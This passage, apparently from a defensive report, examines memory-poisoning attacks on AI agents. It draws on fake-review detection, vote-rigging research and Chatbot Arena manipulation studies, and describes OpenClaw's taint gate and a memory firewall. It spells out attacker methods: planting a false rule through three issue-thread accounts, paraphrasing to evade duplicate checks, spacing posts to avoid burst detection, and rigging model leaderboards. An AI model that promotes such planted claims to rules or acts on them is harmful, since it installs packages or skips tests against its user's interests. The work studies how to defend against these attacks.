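When the false claim comes from a web page, the score applies to the wrong party. The page's author has no score. The user's own agent reads the page and writes the memory, so the agent's score falls if the software detects a contradiction.

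## Evidence from fake-review detection

Review sites have the same problem on a much larger scale. A shopper who sees fifty five-star reviews can't tell whether fifty customers liked the product or one seller paid for all the reviews. Economists have measured how often businesses plant reviews, and computer scientists have developed ways to detect planted reviews. Most of these methods depend on records that a site keeps about every account, and a single agent has much less data.

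### How common fake reviews are

Writers of fake reviews try to make them look genuine, so researchers have had to measure them indirectly. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) used Yelp's filter, which marked about 16% of restaurant reviews as suspicious. These reviews were more common for restaurants that had low ratings, were independent or had close competitors. The 16% is an imperfect measure of fake reviews because the filter can miss fakes and remove honest reviews.

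In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared the reviews of 2,931 US hotels on two sites instead of trying to classify individual reviews. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night there through the site in the previous six months. If a hotel's reviews were unusually good on TripAdvisor but not on Expedia, some of the TripAdvisor reviews might be fake.

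The gap was largest where hotels had the most to gain from faking reviews. An independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. A hotel next door to such an independent hotel had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews. These estimates are differences between types of hotel, so they don't give the total number of fake reviews.

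A similar comparison could help with agent memory. If a claim about a project keeps appearing in public issue threads but never in reports from people whose code the maintainers have accepted, that is a reason for suspicion.

Requiring a purchase makes faking more expensive, but sellers can pay for the purchase. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) observed Amazon sellers recruiting reviewers in private Facebook groups. The sellers refunded the product's price after a five-star review and, in about 15% of cases, added a commission averaging $6.24. On a typical day the researchers found about 23 groups, with an average of 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews per group. Because the reviewers really bought the products, Amazon labeled their reviews as verified purchases.

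The researchers followed about 1,500 products that were buying reviews:

- The number of reviews per week roughly doubled.
- The average rating rose but fell back within two to four weeks.
- Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, after more than 100 days on average.
- Once the sellers stopped buying, the share of one-star reviews rose, which suggests that the fakes had misled customers.

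The delay would be a serious problem for an agent that promotes a pattern within 30 days. If a site deletes the planted posts on day 100, the rule is already in curated memory. The deletion helps only if the rule cites its evidence and the system periodically checks that the evidence still exists.

The newest estimate comes from Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026). In *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, they looked for signs of coordinated recruitment in a public collection of Amazon reviews from 2023. About one in eight verified five-star reviews, and nearly one in five of all five-star reviews, belonged to groups with strong signs of such recruitment. Some reviews in these groups may be honest.

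This estimate depends on who reviewed what, so it doesn't show how many of the reviews a language model wrote. Language models make convincing text almost effortless to produce, but a verified review still requires an account and a purchase. An issue thread requires only an account, so using a language model removes a larger share of the work of planting one.

### Clues in the text

Text classifiers learn to separate fake reviews from real ones by their wording. In an early example described by Mayzlin and colleagues, Ott and colleagues paid people online to write fake hotel reviews and compared them with five-star reviews from TripAdvisor. The real reviews described physical space more specifically.

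But the paid writers had never visited the hotels, so a classifier trained on their reviews might miss a fake by a hotel employee, who could describe the rooms accurately. The recruited Amazon reviewers had the product, and sellers encouraged them to write long reviews with photos.

For agent memory, a classifier would have to use the original page, because the agent writes its notes in its own words, which removes most clues to who wrote the original. A classifier can work from a single post, which helps when the agent has only three posts, but a well-written false bug report may contain no clues.

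Checking for near-duplicates also needs very little data, because the software only has to compare the three posts with one another. But paraphrased posts evade this check, as in the shared-memory simulation.

### Bursts in time

Sellers who buy reviews usually want them soon, so the reviews tend to arrive in bursts. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts found by Overgoor and colleagues' method, 87 were for products for which the researchers had independently seen reviewers being recruited on Facebook. The method also identified 92% of known recruited reviewers, though that figure doesn't measure how many honest reviewers it wrongly flags.

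An agent could check for bursts with only three observations if it knew how often such observations normally occur. Suppose a project gets one report of a certain problem every 30 days on average, at random times. Three or more reports would then arrive on fewer than one day in 100,000, but in about 8% of 30-day periods.

The check should use the dates when people posted, not when the agent read the posts, but it would still have two weaknesses. A faulty software release can produce dozens of honest reports in an afternoon, which is when an agent most needs to learn quickly. An attacker can also evade the check by waiting. Sellers already ask recruited reviewers to wait about ten days after the purchase before posting, and three posts spread over three weeks would still meet the 30-day condition in pskoett's skill.

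### Accounts that act together

Someone who runs or hires a group of accounts will usually use them more than once. Hollenbeck told Nautilus that sellers who buy fake reviews must get them from a relatively small number of people, so the same reviewers keep turning up. In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), He, Hollenbeck and colleagues used this overlap to find products with purchased reviews. They consider the overlap harder for sellers to manipulate than the text of the reviews.

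*Search Rank Fraud De-Anonymization in Online Systems* (2018) describes MCDense, an algorithm that tries to identify accounts that have the same operator. It takes all the accounts that reviewed one app and links those that have also reviewed other apps in common. It then splits the network where the links are weakest, and keeps splitting as long as both parts are more tightly linked than the whole. Each remaining cluster may be the work of one person.

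A promotion counter needs this kind of result so that it could count each cluster once. However, three accounts an attacker created yesterday have no history to compare, so they would have no links. A counter that treated unlinked accounts as independent would still count all three.

#### FRAUDAR

Accounts that review many of the same products form a dense block in the network of reviewers and products. FRAUDAR, which Hooi and colleagues published in 2016, searches for such blocks. It gives each group *S* of accounts and products the score

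*g*(*S*) = (suspicion of the members + suspicion of the reviews between them) / number of members.

Suppose that each review has a suspicion of 1 and that the members, which are accounts and products, have none of their own. Four accounts that all reviewed the same three products have 12 reviews among 7 members, for a score of 12/7, or about 1.7. A customer who reviewed three products that nobody else reviewed has 3 reviews among 4 members, for a score of 3/4, or 0.75.

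A large site has far too many possible groups to check them all, so FRAUDAR takes a shortcut:

1. Start with the whole network.
2. Remove the account or product that contributes least to the total suspicion.
3. Repeat until nothing is left, then return the highest-scoring group along the way.

If the network consists of the two groups above, the score starts at 15/11, or about 1.4. FRAUDAR raises it to 1.7 by removing the customer and the customer's three products, but removing one of the other four accounts then lowers it to 1.5. FRAUDAR therefore returns the four accounts and their three products.

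The shortcut always finds a group with at least half the highest possible score. If the best group's score is *g**, each of its members must contribute at least *g**, because removing a member who contributed less would raise the score. Just before FRAUDAR first removes a member of the best group, that member contributes the least of everyone left, yet still at least *g**, so everyone left contributes at least *g**. Adding up these contributions counts each review twice, once for the account and once for the product, so the total suspicion is at least *g**/2 per member.

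The guarantee applies to the score. A high score doesn't prove fraud, because members of an enthusiastic fan club may also review all the same products.

Fraudsters can try to hide a block by also reviewing popular products. FRAUDAR resists this by weighting each review only by how many reviews the product has, so extra reviews of other products don't change the block's score. But *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) reports that FRAUDAR works less well when fraudulent accounts are less synchronized, for instance when each account reviews only a few of the block's products.

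In the example of the three issue threads, the attacker's three accounts each make one claim, which is the least synchronised pattern possible. The score is 3/4, the same as for three honest developers. More accounts wouldn't make the attack stand out, because the score for a single claim never reaches 1.

These methods also assume a lot of data. According to UCLA Anderson Review, He and colleagues tested their network method on a whole Amazon department, with 65,000 products, 11 million reviews and 6.1 million reviewers. The method flagged about 1,500 products. *Dupin* (2025), which describes fraud detection at the delivery and payments company Grab, concerns networks with billions of links or accounts.

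### Shared errors as evidence of copying

*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) studies how to combine databases that may have copied from one another. Its method relies on the fact that a question usually has one right answer but many wrong ones. Two sources that make the same unusual mistake therefore probably have a common origin, whereas two that agree on the truth may both have checked it.

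In one example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about all five. Another is wrong about three, and two more sources copied from it, so a majority vote gives the wrong employer for three researchers. The method detects the shared mistakes, discounts the copies and gives the right employer for four researchers. When it also gives more weight to accurate sources, it gets all five right.

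For a test on real data, the researchers assumed that an independent source is wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its entries. Two independent sources then make the same mistake with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 100 = 0.0004. If one copies from the other, the probability is about 0.16. One shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by about 400. A shared correct answer multiplies them by only 1.2, and a disagreement multiplies them by 0.2.

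The researchers started with a 20% chance that any two sources were dependent, or odds of 1 to 4. The odds after comparing their entries are then

1/4 × 1.2^(shared truths) × 400^(shared mistakes) × 0.2^(disagreements).

| Comparison of five entries | Probability of copying |
|---|---|
| Five shared truths | 38% |
| Four shared truths, one shared mistake | 99.5% |
| Three shared truths, one shared mistake, one disagreement | 97% |
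| Three shared truths, two disagreements | 2% |

A shared mistake is weaker evidence when there are fewer ways to be wrong. With only two possible wrong answers, it multiplies the odds by about 8 instead of 400, and the 99.5% in the table drops to 81%.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book. Majority voting found the right authors for 71 of 100 books checked by hand. Allowing for copying raised this to 83, and the full method reached 89.

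#### What an agent could compare

The three issue threads share only the claim under consideration, and the agent doesn't know whether that claim is true. Under the same assumptions, sharing such a claim raises the probability that one of two threads copied the other from 20% to only 27%.

The agent would learn more from the details around the claim. If all three threads give the same wrong version number for a piece of software, they probably share an origin. This check needs much less data than the network methods, but it works only if the attacker made a mistake and the agent knows the right version number. Honest copying would produce the same shared error, but a system that counts reports should discount copies too.

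Dong and colleagues keep suspected copies but reduce each source's vote according to the probability that it copied from the sources before it. If each pair among three agreeing sources has a 40% chance of being dependent, the three together have about 2.1 votes. At that rate, an agent with a threshold of three votes would need nine agreeing sources to promote a pattern, so rare problems would seldom qualify, even when reported honestly.

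The researchers also tested deliberate falsification against 25 ordinary sources. When all the false sources copied everything from one another, even 1,000 of them couldn't overturn a single true answer. But four were enough when the source they copied was right about everything else and the others copied only 80% of its entries. Overturning five answers this way took more than 700 false sources. The method therefore protects much better against sources that falsify repeatedly than against otherwise reliable sources that falsify once, and one false answer may be enough to get a rule promoted.

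### Pooling observations across agents

An agent working on one project sees only a small part of what an attacker does. Suppose an attacker uses the same three accounts to plant a claim in each of 100 projects. Each project's agent sees three accounts and one claim, which FRAUDAR would score at 3/4, or 0.75. Combined records would link the three accounts to all 100 projects, and the score would be 300/103, or about 2.9.

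The attacker could avoid this by creating three new accounts for each project, but would then need 300 accounts instead of 3. So pooling helps mainly by making accounts hard to reuse. It would also flag some harmless accounts, such as automated ones that post update notices to thousands of projects.

For public threads, agents wouldn't have to share anything. The code-hosting site already has records of which accounts posted where, and outsiders can collect much of the same information, as Overgoor and colleagues did for Amazon. The site could warn when a group of accounts appears to be acting together.

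Emails, private chats and user corrections are harder to check, because no single site holds them all. Agents would have to send their observations to a common service, and a record of what an agent reads and when can reveal what its owner is working on. For example, a company fixing a security flaw might disclose the flaw through its agent's observations.

Agents could send a fingerprint of each claim instead of the text. But with exact fingerprints, a claim and its paraphrase don't match, and anyone who can guess a claim can compute its fingerprint and look for it. Fingerprints that tolerate paraphrase have to preserve some of the meaning, so they reveal more. A shared service would also have to decide which agents may contribute. Otherwise, an attacker could register fake agents and fill the pool with invented observations.

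### The US rule on fake reviews

The law can deter fake reviews even when nobody can detect them reliably. A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule that took effect in October 2024 bans writing, buying or selling fake reviews. It also bans payment for reviews with a particular sentiment, undisclosed insider reviews, suppression of bad reviews, and fake followers. The rule covers AI-generated reviews too, according to Everything-PR's *FTC Fake Review Rule* (2026). Each violation can cost up to $53,088.

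The FTC was slow to enforce the rule. Its first public step, according to Inside Privacy, was to send warning letters to ten companies in December 2025. National Law Review's *Seeing Stars* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with the makers of TruHeight, a supplement for children, over allegations that included fake reviews by employees and rewards for five-star reviews. In May, the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service over fake reviews of home-repair businesses that didn't exist.

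In November 2026, the clothing retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC allegations that it had suppressed negative reviews, broken shipping promises and made deceptive claims about its suppliers, according to Newsroom America's *SHEIN to Pay $100 Million to Settle FTC Allegations* (2026).

The rule concerns reviews and testimonials by or for businesses, so it probably doesn't apply to a false bug report about how to set up a software project. Penalties also mainly deter those the authorities can identify. A similar rule for agent memory might discourage identifiable businesses, such as the companies Microsoft found planting recommendations in AI assistants, but it would do little against someone with three anonymous accounts.

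## Evidence from rigged votes and rankings

Sites that let their users vote also have trouble with anonymous accounts. A news site that puts an article on its front page after enough votes makes nearly the same decision as an agent that promotes a pattern after three observations. Researchers have measured how many votes it takes to rig such counts and tested several defences.

### Paid votes on Digg

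Digg was a news site where registered users submitted articles and voted on them. The articles it marked as popular appeared on a front page with several million views a day. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes a side market in which people paid to have their articles rated highly.

Digg kept its ranking formula secret to make rankings harder to manipulate, but the number of votes clearly mattered. For *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (2009), Tran, Min and colleagues collected the votes on about 6.5 million articles submitted between December 2004 and September 2008, about 2% of which reached the front page. They recounted the votes with SumUp, their method for limiting how many votes fake accounts can add.

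#### How SumUp counts votes

Like SybilGuard, SumUp assumes that links between people are harder to fake than accounts. It starts from a trusted member, the vote collector, and each vote has to travel to the collector along these links:

1. The collector decides how many votes to collect and divides that many tickets evenly among its own links.
2. Each member who receives tickets keeps one and divides the rest among the links that lead further away.
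3. A link can carry one vote, plus one for each ticket sent along it. The collector's own links carry one vote per ticket.
4. A vote counts only if it can reach the collector along links that still have room.

Suppose a collector has six tickets and two contacts. Each contact receives three tickets, so at most three votes can arrive through each. If the attacker is beyond the tickets' reach, a link from an honest person to the attacker carries one vote, however many fake accounts the attacker has. If the attacker is one of the two contacts, three votes get through, which meets a promotion threshold of three.

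Tran and colleagues proved that a randomly placed link to an attacker lets through, on average,

1 + O((*C*/*n*) log *C*)

votes in a well-connected network, where *C* is the number of tickets and *n* the number of members. With 2,000 tickets and 446,000 members, and ignoring constant factors, this is about 1.03. In tests on a YouTube network of that size, SumUp let through about one fake vote per link, while SybilLimit let through 30. SumUp also collected more than 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of members voted.

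The result was worse than average when one of the collector's four links led to an attacker, with 800 fake votes getting through against 400 honest voters. If the collector reports a vote as fake, SumUp reduces the capacity of every link on that vote's path. Penalising the account would be useless, because the attacker can replace it. One round of this feedback cut the 800 fake votes to 97, and after 12 rounds 90% of the links to attackers were gone. An agent may be harmed before it gets 12 rounds, since promoting one bad rule can be enough.

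#### The recount

Tran and colleagues used Digg's founder as the collector and expected SumUp to accept at least 90% of the votes on a normal article. They treated front-page articles with a much lower share of accepted votes as suspicious, and inspected 30 at each of four cutoffs.

| Share of votes accepted | Articles below that share | Signs of an attack, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41 | 20 |
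| 30% | 131 | 16 |
| 40% | 300 | 16 |
| 50% | 800 | 15 |

The signs included advertising, phishing, and a large share of voters who had registered on the day the article appeared. Nobody knew which votes were fake, and an article popular with newcomers could have looked similar. But articles with a low share also tended to get more negative votes after they reached the front page, which supports the suspicion. Interviews with people who rigged Digg indicate that they usually promoted normal or even good articles for paying clients, so checking the content would have missed many of them.

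SumUp's cap would work for agent memory only if each observation kept the name of the account behind it. Even then, a threshold of three votes would be hard to defend. SumUp keeps at most three incoming links per account by default, so an attacker with 20 honest contacts would still have enough links for three votes.

*Solidago* (2022), a scoring system that runs on the platform Tournesol, already caps each user's voting rights on each item. It turns vouches between users into trust scores and uses those scores to set the voting rights.

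### Stars on GitHub

GitHub users can star a project, and people often treat the star count as a sign of quality. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) linked 18,617 projects and about 301,000 accounts to fake-star campaigns.

A star count could mislead a coding agent choosing between two packages. The number of accounts matters even more for inflated evidence, because GitHub also hosts public issue threads. With 301,000 accounts already taking part in campaigns, an attacker could probably find three easily. Some of these accounts may belong to real people, which would make them even harder to tell from honest ones.

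### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user picks the better answer before seeing the models' names. AI companies use high rankings for publicity, so they have a reason to want more votes.

Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that hiding models' names gave little protection against rigged votes. A simple classifier based on word counts could tell with more than 95% accuracy whether an answer came from a chosen model. Using records of about 1.7 million real votes, they then simulated an attacker who votes for that model whenever it appears.

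| Change in rank | Rigged votes | Comparisons the attacker had to start |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The last column is much larger because the chosen model rarely appeared. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way around this. Chatbot Arena gives each model a score *θ* so that the probability of model *i* beating model *j* is

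1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ))).

The software fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also change the chosen model's score. In an idealised test where the attacker knew every model's identity, 20,000 rigged votes raised a model by about 10 places on average when the attacker used every comparison, but by 4 when the attacker used only those involving the chosen model.

#### What the operators changed

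Huang and colleagues reported the problem in August 2024 and worked with Chatbot Arena on defences. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and it discarded votes when an answer revealed a model's name. It then began adding logins and CAPTCHAs. At the time, the operators knew of no attempt to rig the ranking. Both studies ran on copies of the data, so they measured the effect rigged votes would have if the site accepted them. The live defences would have blocked some of those votes.

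Selective disclosure of scores can also give a competitor an advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that some companies could choose which scores to disclose. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes parts of that account. An attacker with a private copy of an agent could similarly test many versions of a claim and post only the ones the agent records.

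#### Results from 2026

Later work has mostly lowered estimates of the effort an attack takes. *InterPol* (2026) describes a better classifier and an attacker who also votes against higher-ranked competitors. Moving a model from fifth place to first took 22,200 comparisons with votes against competitors, down from 45,800 without them.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used a public set of more than 100,000 votes on 55 models. Rigging less than 2% of the votes was typically enough to raise a model two or three places, and up to 10,000 rigged votes raised some models 20 places. The researchers raised other models by up to 15 places by adding copies of opponents that those models usually beat but their rivals beat less often. Choosing prompts in a language the model handled well also helped. Together, the methods raised a model by up to 45 places.

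*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports the smallest numbers of votes needed to change a ranking. In a set of 57,477 votes, reversing 3 well-chosen votes, removing 5 or adding 9 was enough to change the top model. An attacker on the live site couldn't reverse or remove other people's votes, but the result shows that when two candidates are nearly level, the gap between them matters much more than the number of votes. Other datasets were more stable. In one with 3,355 votes, adding up to 5% more didn't change the leader.

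The same is true of a promotion threshold. If a false pattern already has two honest but mistaken observations behind it, an attacker needs to plant only one more to reach a threshold of three. An attacker who exploits a common misunderstanding can therefore get a rule promoted with less effort than one who invents a claim.

In Oyarhoseini and colleagues' tests, randomly chosen changes barely affected the ranking, so it is much more robust to accidents than to deliberate attacks. They also tried a stricter test, in which the new model had to lead by more than the statistical uncertainty. This required about 13 times as many changes on average, though several datasets still failed. A promotion rule could use a similar margin, but it would also delay the promotion of legitimate patterns.

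### Rate limits and vote filters

Huang and colleagues estimate the cost of an attack as

⌈*N*/*m*⌉ × cost per account + *N* × cost per action + cost of the classifier.

*N* is the number of actions needed and *m* is the number each account may take. The brackets mean the number of accounts is rounded up. Without any defences, the total is little more than the cost of the classifier, about $440.

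If the site allowed 100 comparisons per account, moving a model from fifth to first would take 206,000 comparisons and 2,060 accounts. At invented prices of $1 per account and $0.002 per CAPTCHA, this would cost about $2,900. Refusing repeated prompts would add about $450,000, because Huang and colleagues estimate that each new prompt costs about $2.20 to prepare.

The same formula puts the cost of faking the three issue threads at only about $3, even if a limit of one thread per account means the attacker needs three accounts. The attacker also doesn't need to train a classifier, because nobody hides what the vote is about. Rate limits make an attack expensive by adding a small cost to each of many actions, so they do little when the threshold is three.

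Sites can also look for unusual voting. Min and colleagues tested three ways of doing this:

- **Suspending users who repeat the same vote.** This removed about 80% of the gain in rank from an attacker who abstained whenever the chosen model was absent.
- **Comparing each user's votes with normal behaviour.** This worked until the attacker cast about 20% of votes normally. Detection then fell to 20%, while the attacker lost less than 15% of the gain in rank.
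- **Discarding surprising votes.** The strictest setting still let models rise by six or seven places.

Each check needs either a history of votes from the same user or a reliable earlier ranking, and an account that posts one bug report provides neither. Discarding surprising evidence would also be a poor rule for memory, since an agent most needs to learn what it didn't expect.

Some sites could give votes from new accounts less weight. At each cutoff in the Digg sample, between 7 and 11 of the 30 articles got more than 30% of their votes from accounts registered that day, so an age rule would have discounted many suspicious votes. But Tran and colleagues didn't test one, and Digg's attackers had no reason to prepare older accounts. The sample therefore provides little evidence of how they would have responded to such a rule.

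### The influence limiter

Resnick and Sami's influence limiter, designed for recommender systems, gives raters influence only as their ratings prove accurate. The system records how far each rating moves its prediction of whether someone will like an item. Once that person has tried the item, the system checks whether the rating made the prediction better or worse.

Each rater has a budget, *R*, which starts at *c*/*n*. Here *n* is the number of fake raters the designer wants to withstand and *c* is the total damage the designer will accept. With squared error as the measure, the following rule fits their description:

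*β* = the smaller of 1 and *R*

new prediction = old prediction + *β* × (rater's prediction − old prediction)

new *R* = *R* + (old squared error − new squared error)

Moving a fraction *β* of the way towards a wrong answer raises the squared error by at most *β*, so the budget can't fall below zero. Each rater's net damage is therefore at most the starting budget, and *n* fake raters can do at most *c* in total.

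#### One round with numbers

In this example, a system for agent memory predicts whether claims are true. It allows up to 100 fake accounts to cause total damage of at most 1, so each new account starts with a budget of 0.01. The current prediction for a claim is 0.50, and a new account reports that the claim is certainly true.

| | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.500 | 0.505 |
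| Squared error if the claim is true | 0.2500 | 0.2450 |
| Squared error if the claim is false | 0.2500 | 0.2550 |
| Account's budget if the claim is true | 0.0100 | 0.0150 |
| Account's budget if the claim is false | 0.0100 | 0.0050 |

Three new accounts would raise the prediction to only 0.515, and 100 would raise it to about 0.82. An account that kept making correct reports under the same conditions would reach full influence after 13 of them.

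This would stop the three issue threads, but it would also ignore three honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami proved that some such loss is unavoidable. In the worst case, any system with their guarantee must discard information from each honest rater, and the amount grows with log(*n*/*c*). A system that withstood an unlimited number of fake raters would have to discard everything.

Copying earlier reports earns very little, because once they have moved the prediction to 0.99, another correct report can reduce the squared error by at most 0.0001. *Bounded-Regret Sequential Learning using Prediction Markets* (Kutty and Sami, 2011) developed the idea into a more general method that works like a betting market. It also allowed for attackers who plant a report now to cause errors after later honest reports arrive, whereas the original limiter measures only a report's immediate effect.

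#### Which outcomes could settle the score?

The limiter depends on learning the truth afterwards. In a recommender system, the truth comes from the person who receives the recommendation, whose opinion the attacker doesn't control. For a coding agent, a trial build that the attacker can't influence could settle some claims, but many of the rules an attacker would want can't be tested this way.

Using the agent's later behaviour as the outcome would be a mistake, because an agent that follows a false rule without flagging a problem would seem to confirm it, and the attacker's budget would grow.

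An attacker can also make 13 useful reports about minor matters, then use the budget on one harmful claim. The accounting would still balance because it measures prediction errors, and a wrong formatting preference counts the same as a wrong instruction to install a package. A designer could keep separate budgets for different kinds of rule, or deduct more for errors that would do more harm.

### Hidden counts and random cutoffs

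Digg's secret formula doesn't seem to have stopped people from buying votes, though nobody can tell how many more attacks a public one would have attracted. In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) observes that many reputation systems rely on secret algorithms and compares this to cryptography before it had a formal theory of security.

Publishing slightly inaccurate scores can protect a ranking from rigged votes better than publishing none. An attacker on Chatbot Arena can avoid detection by voting in line with the public ranking whenever the target model is absent. Huang and colleagues tested adding random noise to the published scores. An attacker who follows those scores copies the noise, which makes the fake votes detectable. More noise made detection easier but put more models in the wrong order for honest readers.

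Outside publishers usually can't see an agent's counts, so agent memory already has some secrecy, though OpenClaw and pskoett's skill publish their thresholds. An attacker who knew neither the count nor the threshold could still post more copies than any reasonable threshold would require.

A random cutoff forces an attacker to plant more observations to be sure of success. If the software picks a whole number from three to seven for each pattern, three planted observations have a 20% chance of being enough, while seven always are. The software has to pick once and keep the number, because if it picked again every night, three observations would have an 89% chance of passing within ten nights. A random cutoff also means that honest patterns need five observations on average instead of three, which is a large drawback for a defense that only makes the attacker post four more times.

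### Lists of the most common items

Some systems look for the most frequent items instead of using a fixed threshold. A service that pools observations from many agents might list the ten problems that agents report most often, so the cutoff is the number of reports for the tenth problem. If 30,000 of a million agents report the tenth problem and 2,000 report the attacker's false one, the attacker would need slightly more than 28,000 fake agents to put it on the list.

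Privacy protection can make this much easier. As the discussion of fake reviews noted, an agent's observations can reveal what its owner is working on. One common protection is randomised response, in which the agent's software sometimes sends the opposite of the true answer. If it sends the truth with probability *p*, the service can estimate the number of agents with a problem as

(yes answers − (1 − *p*) × all answers) / (2*p* − 1).

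No single answer reveals much, but the errors largely cancel out over a million agents. A fake agent can ignore the procedure and always answer yes, in which case the correction counts it as *p*/(2*p* − 1) agents.

| Chance of sending the truth | One fake agent counts as | Fake agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | about 28,000 |
| 75% | 1.5 | about 18,700 |
| 55% | 5.5 | about 5,100 |

The table ignores random error, which would sometimes help the attacker and sometimes not. Stronger privacy makes each fake agent more powerful because the service has to magnify a weaker signal. The service could instead collect true answers and add noise to the totals. Each fake agent would then count only once, but users would have to trust the service with what their agents had seen.

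## Defences built for agent memory

An agent's memory system can also promote text to a rule based on its source, regardless of how often it recurs, so that text from a stranger never becomes a rule. OpenClaw already does a version of this, and several research systems apply the same idea to the agent's actions as well as its memory.

### OpenClaw's source rule

OpenClaw gives each entry in its memory index one of four origin classes:

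- **Owner:** text that the owner typed in a trusted channel.
- **Agent:** text that the agent derived from the owner's content.
- **Untrusted:** text derived from web pages, tool output or other people in a group chat.
- **System:** OpenClaw's own scaffolding, such as the prompts for heartbeats and scheduled jobs.

As OpenClaw explained in July 2026, software records each entry's source class in a database column outside the text, where the model can't change it. Text saying that a note came from the owner therefore doesn't give it the owner class. If the software can't establish where an entry came from, it assigns the untrusted or system class, never owner. SENTINEL's source labels failed against FARMA because the attacker could choose them, whereas an outside publisher can't choose the class in OpenClaw.

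OpenClaw blocks untrusted and system entries from promotion to MEMORY.md. In the November version, the software applies the score, recall and query thresholds, then removes these entries before it builds the prompt for the consolidation model. OpenClaw describes this as "a structural taint gate, not a score penalty". Taint is a mark that carries over from untrusted content to whatever the agent derives from it. If the software subtracted 0.2 from a tainted candidate's score, a candidate scoring 0.95 would still reach the 0.75 threshold. Removing the candidate blocks it whatever its score, and also keeps planted text away from the model that edits the file.

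#### From July to September

In July, the class depended on who had started the turn (one message and everything the agent does in response). If the owner asked the agent to fix a bug and the agent read a planted thread while doing so, what it wrote about the thread inherited the owner's class. OpenClaw's developers acknowledged this gap and left the fix for later. This behaviour is hard to reconcile with an example on the same page, in which the agent's summary of a poisoned web page is labelled untrusted.

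By September, OpenClaw had a stricter rule. Once a tool returns something from the network, every later message from the agent in that turn counts as untrusted for memory, whoever started the turn.

Under the July rule, the agent's notes on the three issue threads could have qualified for promotion if the owner had asked for the work. Under the September rule, they can't qualify, no matter how many threads there are.

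#### What the rule doesn't cover

The developers state that the gate doesn't stop tools with the required access from writing to files directly, and that it "does not establish immunity to every poisoning attack". For example, if messages in a thread lead an agent to edit MEMORY.md directly, the edit bypasses the gate.

The September description also leaves some cases open. It covers taint only within a turn, so if the owner's next message is "What did you find?", the agent might repeat a claim from the tainted turn in an unmarked reply. A stranger's text in a repository that the agent downloaded last week may not count as coming from the network. And if an owner pastes a bug report into the chat, the software can't distinguish it from text the owner typed.

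The rule can also discard good lessons. If the agent opens a documentation page at the start of a turn and then spends an hour debugging, everything it writes afterwards is untrusted, including what it learned from its own failed commands. According to the July page, when OpenClaw saves notes before condensing a long session, the whole file gets the trust class of its least trusted content. An outsider might therefore be able to block a day's good lessons with one planted remark.

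PerMIT, by Jiang and colleagues, is stricter than OpenClaw because it gives text that the agent composes no authority of its own. OpenClaw allows text from the agent class to be promoted, so it relies more heavily on tracing that text correctly.

### A firewall between memory and tools

Xu, Xiao and colleagues propose a memory firewall in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*. It controls what a memory can lead the agent to do, whereas OpenClaw's gate controls what enters curated memory. The firewall targets notes that present a web page's suggestion as the user's own habit.

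The firewall works in three steps:

1. When the agent writes a note, the platform records its source and trust level in fields that the model can't write.
2. When the agent proposes a tool call, the software finds the memories behind each argument, such as a recipient, file or web address.
3. It compares the least trusted of those memories with the level of trust that the action requires.

Reading information requires only external support, and navigation requires support from the user's history. Actions that change something, spend money or involve credentials require a recorded confirmation from the user. The check applies to each argument separately, so a confirmed memory about one recipient can't authorise a payment to another.

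The attacker in this threat model controls web pages, emails and other outside text, but can't alter the platform's records or trick the user into a genuine confirmation. In a test of 30 synthetic attacks with memories written by the small model Qwen2.5-14B, 93% succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with the firewall. With a content filter, 20% succeeded, but the filter blocked half of the 12 legitimate actions, all of which the firewall allowed. The user had already confirmed those actions, so the test doesn't show how often users would have to confirm an action.

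Naming sources in notes did not prevent the attack when nothing enforced the limits. With a smaller model as the memory writer, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with these notes, compared with 87% for ordinary notes. This fits Kwon's finding that models hardly respond to attribution.

The firewall needs to retrieve both a memory and the user confirmation that supports it. With 20 irrelevant memories in the store, 79% of legitimate actions succeeded when the agent retrieved 10 memories, and 99% when it retrieved 20. Removing a fifth of the source records let no attacks through, but reduced the success rate of legitimate actions to 81%. Corrupting records was more dangerous than removing them. Attacks succeeded about 9% of the time when 10% of confirmations were forged, and 11% when 10% of actions had a risk label that was too low.

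Suppose the false claim in the running example is that developers must install a certain package. The package name in the install command comes from an external memory, so the owner has to confirm it. Two more threads don't change this, because whether confirmation is needed depends on the least trusted memory. But if the false rule is to skip a test, the agent makes no tool call for the firewall to check.

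### MemLineage

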